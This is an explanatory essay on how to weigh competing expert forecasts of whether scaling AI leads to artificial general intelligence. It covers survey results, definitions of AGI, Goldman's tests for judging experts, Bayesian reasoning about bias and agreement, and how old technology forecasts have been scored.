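# Which experts to trust on whether scaling leads to artificial general intelligence

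## The question and the groups of experts who answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades, and much of the difference depends on whose opinions the forecaster counts.

The best-known disagreement is between academic researchers and the heads of AI companies. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Company heads predict AGI within a few years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in August 2026 that the company would have a system he considers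 AGI before the end of that year, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

The experts answered slightly different questions. The AAAI's respondents judged whether a method would work, whereas Altman and Hassabis predicted when AGI would arrive. A person can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI soon, because somebody may find the missing methods in time. Hassabis seems to leave room for this, since in April 2026 he listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. Other experts contradict each other directly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models can go is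 over and that "it is going to go to AGI" (full interview in Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) contrasts his remark with the optimism of Altman and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

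### Language models and scaling

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network, i.e. a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. An algorithm compares this guess with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, including a question, which it continues with an answer. Developers then train it further, e.g. on human ratings of its answers and on mathematics or programming tasks that a computer can check. If they also let it use software tools and work through many steps, the industry calls it an agent.

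Scaling means improving such models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, mostly with existing methods. The case for it began with measurements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites work from 2020 and 2022 that found regular relations between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. Each time developers multiply the computing power by a given factor, the error in predicting text shrinks by roughly the same proportion as it did the time before. But nobody has a formula for converting that error into a measure of a model's ability to run a laboratory or a law firm. Optimists and sceptics about scaling can therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence.

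It is also unclear which methods count as "existing". The AAAI's question covered current AI approaches in general, while LeCun spoke only of language models. People might also disagree about whether training on checkable tasks is more scaling or a new method, so two people with the same expectations for the next five years could give opposite answers.

### Why AGI has several definitions

Different groups define AGI according to their interests. Companies and economists care about paid work, cognitive scientists about the range of human abilities, and forecasters need something that a judge could later confirm. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Hassabis asks for the full range of human cognitive abilities and has proposed a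 severe test, which The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes. A system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The largest surveys of AI researchers, by the research group AI Impacts, ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than artificial general intelligence. They define HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Some older work defined it more weakly, as machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. A date for HLMI therefore means little without knowing which definition the respondents saw.

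The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters a more exact definition. AGI is a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, sets four conditions, one of which concerns robots. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a nonprofit that gives career advice, criticises these conditions for requiring robotic skill, in which AI lags, and for omitting long projects and scientific insight. A model could therefore meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Conversely, a system that did all office work cheaply but could not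 control a robot would count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but not under Metaculus's.

Forecasters may also be predicting different stages. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from measurable effects on the economy. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They do not think definitions explain all the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

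### Expert groups

An expert group is the set of people whose opinions a forecaster decides to count. Some writers call it an expert reference class, which can be confused with the class used in reference class forecasting, an older technique that grew out of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on planning errors. In that technique, the class consists of past events rather than people. To estimate the cost of a new railway tunnel, for example, a forecaster checks how far finished tunnels went over budget and corrects the present estimate accordingly. The technique is hard to apply to AGI, which Sarma and colleagues call unprecedented, adding that historical analogies are of limited value. This is one reason why AGI forecasts rely so heavily on judgement, which makes the choice of experts important.

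Company heads are the chief executives, founders and chief scientists of the companies that build the most capable models. They know about systems that the public has not seen, but they also have a financial interest in the answer. Their technical staff share much of this knowledge but speak in public less often.

Laureates and other senior academics have the strongest scientific reputations. The Turing Award winners who come up most often in this debate are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, and they disagree with one another. Published AI researchers, meaning people with recent papers in the field, are a far larger group. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of them in 2023. Most are specialists, and a specialist in one type of algorithm may not know much about where the whole field is heading.

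The remaining groups get their standing from forecasting rather than AI research. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its panel, says that most earned the title in the original tournaments and that others joined later after forecasting accurately on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Open forecasting communities such as Metaculus admit anyone and combine the answers. Metaculus's AGI question has received nearly 2,000 forecasts, apparently from people more interested in AI than most. Samotsvety, a small team of very successful forecasters who have studied AI closely, falls between these two groups.

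Software may soon compete with all of these groups. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to less ordinary ones. The date of AGI is surely one of the less ordinary questions.

The groups overlap. LeCun was a laureate, an academic and Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his remark about scaling. The panel behind AAAI (2025) included researchers from IBM, Microsoft and Sony as well as professors, and the outside contributors to its chapter on AGI were Bengio and two company researchers, one from Google and one from Microsoft. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for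 the companies that pursue them. If he is right, the difference in opinion between companies and universities partly reflects who chose to work where, and a forecaster who trusts only one side is to some extent choosing the answer in advance.

### How far the choice moves the date

80,000 Hours compared five groups by the year by which each gives AGI a 25% chance.

| Group | Date of forecast | What the group forecast | 25% chance by |
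|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads | January 2025 | AGI, with no clear definition | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | AGI under four conditions, including robotics | 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | As for Metaculus | about 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | about 2032 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | As for Metaculus | 2047 |

Several of these figures are years old, and none should be taken as a current forecast. They do show how much the choice of group matters, since the date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving ranges from 2026 to 2047. The figure for company heads is the least reliable, because 80,000 Hours reports that they expect AGI in two to five years but does not explain how it turned this into a 25% date.

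Different definitions cannot explain the whole spread, since three of the groups used the same one. Samotsvety and the superforecasters both had excellent records and gave their forecasts about a year apart, yet their dates differ by some 18 years. The superforecasters finished in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to forecast earlier dates. Samotsvety's forecast moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023, so the timing probably explains part of the gap. Some of it may come from Samotsvety's greater knowledge of AI, or from the tendency of people who find AI important to study it. The two dates alone are not enough to separate these causes.

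Forecasts have since moved in both directions. By February 2026 the Metaculus forecast had moved later, to a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In spring 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2047. The 2022 group had given only a 25% chance of AGI by that year, but the 2026 median uses a different definition and assumes that AGI arrives this century.

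### Point predictions and probabilities

A point prediction names only a date. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closes its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the prediction comes without a definition, so nobody can say in advance what would count as success. Even with a good definition, readers would not know how sure Benaich is, because someone with 55% confidence and someone with 99% could make the same prediction. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying in September 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if no model could do things by 2030 that people cannot. That suggests a high probability but doesn't give a number.

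In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes this condition and gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers need not combine this neatly. The experts' unconditional 25% date, the one to compare with the table above, is therefore a few years after 2039.

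Not every percentage in this debate is a probability. The AAAI's 76% is the share of respondents who doubted that scaling would succeed, not the chance that it will fail. Those respondents might all have been only mildly doubtful, or all nearly certain. In August 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, estimated that the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. His figure is a judgement of progress, and Infobae points out that the scale he used does not exist outside the company.

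The two kinds of forecast also fail differently. If 2027 ends without AGI, under whatever definition Benaich accepts, then "AGI 2027" was wrong. A forecaster who gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2026 also thought there was a 75% chance it wouldn't, so its absence would hardly count against the forecast. To judge whether to trust the 25%, a reader needs many of that person's forecasts on questions whose answers are already known.

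## Tests for deciding which experts to trust

Most people who want to know whether scaling will lead to AGI can't check the technical claims on either side, so they have to judge the people who make them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably do this when two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert offers
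- how many other experts agree with each of them
- credentials, and ratings by other experts
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use this knowledge to answer new questions. Some people have a reputation for expertise without meeting this definition. In the scaling dispute, someone could be an expert on how neural networks learn but have only the reputation of an expert on when AGI will arrive.

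*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, accepts that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but questions whether assessing the experts instead will reliably lead them to a better-justified belief.

### Arguments and credentials

Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and experts' arguments consist largely of such statements. A reader without training in machine learning can understand the claim that language models don't reason reliably, but can't weigh the experiments for and against it. The reader can still see how each expert handles objections, and one who rebuts every objection while the opponent leaves objections unanswered probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are much weaker evidence, since a good debater or a well-coached witness can give them without superior knowledge.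 Company heads speak in public as part of their job, so their fluency is weak evidence of expertise. Most readers also see the scaling dispute through short press quotations, which often leave out the other side's reply.

A credential shows that other experts think a person has mastered the methods and accepted facts of a field. The Turing Award, for example, shows that computer scientists think very highly of the winner's past research. It isn't awarded for forecasting. Winners also disagree with one another about AGI, so the award can't settle the question even for someone who trusts it completely.

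Experts with excellent credentials have misjudged AI's future before. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which started AI as a field. The organisers, who included Marvin Minsky and the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon, thought that a carefully chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The problems turned out to be far harder. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade and pointed to the ambiguity of human language as a serious obstacle. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth group should have been the more reliable source. One case doesn't show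 that outsiders usually do better, especially since people remember Dreyfus partly because he was right.

### Interests and biases

An expert who gains from a particular answer deserves less trust, other things being equal. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because the companies may have sponsored studies mainly of drugs that already looked promising. An interest can also distort the judgement of a sincere person.

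Company heads have an obvious stake in the scaling dispute, but academics may have one too. Goldman points out that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence when it competes for funds, and a professor whose own methods compete with language models has something to lose if scaling works. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to notice than one person's shares in a company.

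Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an interest should matter. A statement is good evidence to the extent that the speaker is likelier to make it if it is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the statement if AGI is near ÷ probability of the statement if AGI is not near)

These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anyone's honesty. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader thinks a company head would say "soon" with probability 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.70 if it is not. Hearing "soon" from the company head multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, which raises the probability from 20% to about 25%. The reader thinks a disinterested expert would say "soon" with probability 0.70 if AGI is near and 0.20 if it is not. Hearing "soon" from this expert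 instead multiplies the odds by 3.5, which raises the probability from 20% to about 47%.

| Speaker and statement (illustrative) | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is not near | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company head says "soon" | 0.95 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Disinterested expert says "soon" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 47% |
| Company head says "not soon" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Disinterested expert says "not soon" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 9% |

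The company head's "soon" barely changes the reader's estimate because the reader expected to hear it either way. "Not soon" from the company head would lower the estimate from 20% to 4%, while the same statement from the disinterested expert would lower it only to 9%. A statement against the speaker's interest carries more weight because the interest can't explain it. The same is true when a professor who has spent years on a rival method concedes that scaling will succeed.

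Discounting experts' views because they have a stake in the answer can become an excuse for ignoring the people who know most. 80,000 Hours warns against dismissing the heads of AI companies entirely, since they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. A reader who listened only to people with no stake would also miss most of what insiders know about unreleased models.

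However, a discounted statement is still evidence. In the example, the company head's "soon" raises the probability that AGI is near. It would have no effect only if company heads said "soon" equally often whether or not AGI was near. A reader who thinks inside knowledge makes company heads more careful can lower the 0.70. At 0.40, "soon" would raise the 20% to about 37%. Goldman also lets bias decide between two experts only when the novice has no other reason to prefer one of them, and access to unreleased models is such a reason. The discount applies to claims people make on their own authority. If a company publishes a result that outsiders can check, such as a mathematical proof, its interest hardly matters.

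### Why agreement can count for less than its number suggests

If two disinterested experts from the example both say "soon" and reached their views independently, the reader can multiply the odds by 3.5 twice, which gives about 75%. If one of them merely repeats the other, the reader should stay at 47%.

Goldman derives this from Bayes' theorem. Once an expert has said "soon", the reader should ask how likely a colleague is to agree if AGI is near, and how likely if it is not. The reader then multiplies the odds that AGI is near by the ratio of these two probabilities. For an independent colleague, the ratio is again 3.5. For a colleague who is equally likely to agree whether the expert is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence, even if the colleague follows the expert only 40% of the time. In Goldman's extreme case, followers believe whatever their guru believes,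 so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

Experts can depend on each other in this way without copying each other. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut and one person, Dawn, who tells it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and Dawn says "female", an onlooker should think the two about equally likely, because the millions all used one method and Dawn used another that is just as reliable. Barnett concludes that when an onlooker could have predicted with certainty that a group would agree, the group's shared opinion is only as much evidence as one member's.

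Something similar probably happens on both sides of the scaling dispute. Company heads can all point to the same measurements of how models improve with computing power, and sceptical academics may have learned the same objections from the same few critics. If so, the 76% of the AAAI's respondents who doubted scaling are weaker evidence than the same number of people who had each studied the question separately. How much weaker depends on how the respondents formed their opinions, which we can't tell from the percentage.

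Some philosophers think that Goldman goes too far. Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. He still sees some truth in Goldman's principle, and illustrates it with economists' work on information cascades, in which people follow others' choices rather than their own information, so that a few early choices can produce a large majority. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, points out that someone who checks a source's reliability before adopting its opinion does add some evidence. For example, a researcher who looks for flaws in LeCun's criticism of language models and finds none is not following him blindly.

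It seems reasonable to give an expert majority some weight, and more if its members used different methods or data. But a small group whose members are more reliable and more independent of one another can outweigh a large one.

### Track records and the conditions for skill

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a novice, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day, everyone in the city will know. If an astronomer gets many such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer has special knowledge.

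Useful track records on AGI are scarce. Many public predictions, such as "AGI 2027", are too vague to check. One bold prediction that comes true is little proof of skill, because when many people guess differently, somebody is likely to be right. AGI will also arrive only once, if at all, so any track record must come from other questions, and skill at those may not carry over.

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied the successes of fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, had studied the errors of professional judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for professionals to develop skill that deserves trust. The environment must be regular, with stable relations between the signs a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

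Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did. Stock pickers don't, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it. Kahneman and Klein also regard long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, meaning that outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They cite Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence can't replace these conditions, because people without skill can feel just as sure.

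Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, experts such as astronomers, accountants, chess players and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Experts tend to do well at tasks that repeat, stay the same, divide into parts and provide feedback.

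Armstrong and colleagues apply Shanteau's list to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. They find only one clearly favourable feature, that people expect such predictions to contain errors. Otherwise the task looks very unpromising, because the event is unique, forecasters get almost no feedback and the experts disagree about which evidence is relevant.

An intuition about the date of AGI therefore deserves little trust, even from an expert of any group. Forecasts that rest on explicit reasoning may do better. Kahneman and Klein accept that statistical models can beat both chance and human judges when cues are only weakly predictive. Armstrong and colleagues expect the best predictions to come from models that break the question into parts.

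How well such a model works for AGI depends partly on whether scaling is enough. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which requires only hard work and resources, from insight, which requires a new idea. Forecasters can extrapolate from past progress if AGI needs only more computing power and data, but if it needs new ideas, its date is about as hard to predict as that of a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture. Doubts about scaling are therefore a reason to be less certain about when AGI will arrive, but they don't by themselves support a confident forecast that it is many decades away.

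### Building AI and predicting it

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the analyst nor the clients can easily tell where the skill ends, and success at short-term tasks can make a professional overconfident about long-term ones.

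Expertise in AI is probably divided in the same way. Researchers who train models find out fairly quickly whether an idea has worked, so they may well develop good judgement about what the next model will be able to do. But they get little practice estimating when a whole field will reach a distant goal. 80,000 Hours adds that they are not necessarily well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state may not match how often the predicted events happen.

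Unlike AI researchers, superforecasters have good forecasting records, but they often know less about AI. 80,000 Hours doubts that skill at predicting the near future extends to distant and radically new events. A reader who prefers either group is guessing whether a weaker forecasting record or less knowledge of AI does more harm.

### Which group an expert belongs to

Anyone who judges experts by the groups they belong to also faces the reference class problem. To estimate the chance that a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live to 80, an insurer could look at the records of 50-year-olds, of smokers or of marathon runners, and each would give a different answer. The philosopher Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* argues that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency.

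People who make AGI forecasts can also be classified in many ways. LeCun, for example, belonged to several groups when he made his remark about scaling. Readers may count him as one more academic in a sceptical majority, but if they count him as a company scientist, his remark should carry extra weight because it went against his employer's apparent interest.

How researchers sort people into experts and non-experts can also change their results. Armstrong and colleagues reported that the two groups made similar predictions about when AI would arrive. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) traced this finding to a mistake in an earlier paper. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently mistaken a spreadsheet column showing how each person arrived at a prediction for a record of who was an expert. Some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil,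 therefore appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictors' occupations. Among predictions by researchers who worked specifically on AGI, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but this is the difference one would expect if optimists are more likely to choose to work on AGI. Forecasters who rely on AI researchers therefore also have to choose which AI researchers to trust.

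Narrower groups seem more relevant, but they have fewer members and shorter track records. The narrowest group is a single expert, who has never predicted the arrival of AGI and then seen the outcome. No general rule determines how narrow the group should be. Forecasters can at least choose the groups before looking at their members' predictions, and then check how much the answer changes when they group the experts differently.

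## How forecasting records are scored, and what reviews of old technology forecasts found

Goldman thinks track records are the best evidence a novice can have about experts, but using them requires someone to score old forecasts. This is simple when the forecaster gave probabilities on questions with fixed criteria. Most public statements about AI, and most of the old technology forecasts that researchers have reviewed, were not made this way, so the grader has to make choices that can change the result a great deal.

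### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score uses only the probability q that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(q)

A lower score is better on both, and a forecaster's record is their average score over all questions. In the invented example below, three people forecast the same four events, three of which happen.

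| Forecaster (invented) | Probability given to each event | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Undecided | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Bold | 99% | 0.245 | 1.16 |

The bold forecaster was almost certain in all four forecasts and wrong in one. On the Brier score, this is slightly better than saying 50% every time, but on the logarithmic score it is much worse, because the one error adds a penalty of 4.6 points. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters most for people who speak with near certainty, as Brockman does about text models.

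Both rules reward people for stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. If the grader only counted how often the outcome a forecaster called more likely happened, exaggerating would not worsen their score.

Calibration is a separate property. To check it, a grader takes all the events to which a forecaster gave, for example, a 90% chance and counts how many happened. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* checked calibration on about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that events happened about as often as the combined forecasts implied, but that the forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

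Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten forecasts at 90% has about a one-in-four chance of getting eight or fewer right.

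### Difficulty and baselines

Two people's average scores are comparable only if they answered equally difficult questions. Suppose one forecaster answers questions about rare events, of which 5% happen, and gets a Brier score of 0.10. Another answers questions on which half the events happen and gets 0.20. The first score looks better, but simply saying 5% every time would have earned 0.0475 on the rare events, while saying 50% every time would have earned 0.25 on the others. A common correction divides by the score of such a baseline:

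skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

The first forecaster's skill score is about −1.1, which is much worse than the baseline, and the second's is 0.2. When many people answer the same questions, a grader can instead compare each person's score on each question with the average of the others' scores, which also corrects for difficulty.

The baseline should be something that anyone could have used at the time. The two usual baselines are no change and a continuation of the recent trend. While AI models are improving quickly, anyone can beat "no change" without special knowledge by predicting that every test result will rise. Extending the trend is harder to beat, though in many fields it would have done badly. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay points out that someone who in 1966 had projected past progress in materials,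 transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. The projection would have been too low only in electronics. Part of the dispute over scaling is whether AI will continue to progress as electronics did.

### Why many AI questions can amount to one

A long list of resolved questions can be weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the questions may all depend on the same thing. If AI progress in some year is faster than most people expected, models will probably pass the mathematics, programming and science tests on a forecaster's list. Someone who simply expected fast progress will do well on all of them.

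Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If n scores each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r, then the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent scores it would be σ² divided by their number. The number of independent questions that would give an equally reliable average is therefore:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.8 count as 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2, independent questions. A hundred count as about 1.25, which is the maximum, because the formula approaches 1/r as the number of questions grows. At a correlation of 0.2, ten questions count as about 3.6. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the true correlation depends on which questions are asked and over what period.

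Adding more questions about the same two years therefore doesn't improve a forecasting contest about AI much. Organizers could add questions about other periods, which takes time, or about other subjects such as elections. Election forecasts are more independent of AI forecasts, but for the same reason they reveal less about whether a person understands AI.

### Grading vague statements

Before graders can score a loosely worded prediction, they have to decide what it means. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed dated predictions of human-level AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected, and reduced each one to a single year. If a person gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint. If a person gave a date only for partial AI, or for AI far beyond the human level, he used that date unchanged.

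AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a revised version of the same collection, notes that the midpoint rule can place predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the people making them probably don't mean dates that far apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the year from which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. This rule also gives some odd results, since it records someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as predicting 3000.

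A forecaster's score can depend more on the grader's strictness than on the forecaster's skill. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, citing a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. Dan Luu, who regraded the predictions of several well-known futurists, checked the same list and found that 7% were accurate. Luu also graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Half were right as written, but Yegge would get seven or eight out of nine if Luu gave credit for the right general direction, as graders often do for futurists.

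Partial credit has a similar effect. The State of AI Report (2026), the annual review that predicted "AGI 2027", has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count half. For the ten forecasts made in 2025, the two scores are 20% and 45%. The report publishes all its forecasts and a reason for each verdict, so it is easier to check than most, but the grading is not independent. The report argues that 50% is the wrong standard because most of its forecasts concern unlikely events. This is a fair point, but without a probability for each event, nobody can tell how unlikely they were.

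Many of the report's missed forecasts got the direction right but the timing wrong. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) illustrate the scoring problem in *Forecasting AI Progress* with a question about whether an event will happen by 7 July. If it happens on 14 July, a forecaster who gave it a high probability gets a bad score despite being almost right. They avoid this by fitting a curve to each person's answers, which gives a probability for every date. A grader can then add up the Brier scores for all the dates, so an event that comes a week late worsens the total much less than one that comes ten years late. A forecast such as "AGI 2027" gives only one date, so nobody can grade it this way.

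Graders also know what happened, so they can easily read a later invention into an old prediction. In 1964, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted telephones with screens for studying documents and reading passages from books. This now sounds like a smartphone, but in 1964 it could equally have described a videophone on a desk. Hiding the forecaster's name doesn't remove this hindsight, and neither does having several graders work separately, because they all share it.

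Finally, a track record depends on which predictions somebody chose to grade. Luu points out that a person who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 successes to advertise. People also remember spectacular errors, so a list of famous quotations can make a forecaster look worse than a complete record would. AI Impacts compared public statements about human-level AI with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later. The comparison is rough, and about half of the surveys showed little difference, but the direction is plausible because people with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them and journalists are more likely to print them. Anyone who uses press quotations to compare company heads with laureates is therefore comparing selected views from both groups.

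### How often old technology forecasts came true

AGI forecasts can't yet be graded against its arrival, so researchers have looked at how accurate forecasts of earlier technologies were. The best-known test is of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. The book lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts graded those predictions. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covers earlier predictions by Americans.

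More recent reviews cover government and military forecasting as well as popular writers. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested which features of a forecast are associated with accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports how the firm Arb Research graded predictions in non-fiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

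| Review | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process of being fulfilled | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts from published documents | Event within 30% of the predicted time span | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
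| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about 2020 | Technology demonstrated, on sale or in use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Leech | Predictions at least 30 years ahead | Correct, leaving out ambiguous cases | Asimov 44%, Clarke 47%, Heinlein 32% |

The two studies scored forecasts differently, so their results do not establish that military forecasters are better than the others. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near the predicted date. An event forecast in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti only asked whether the technology existed by 2020 in any technologically developed country, so a device that appeared twenty years early counted in full. They also removed caveats, so "It is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available". This could lower the score of a careful forecaster whose technology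 failed to appear, but it also gave full credit to a forecaster who had only called a technology possible, if it did appear.

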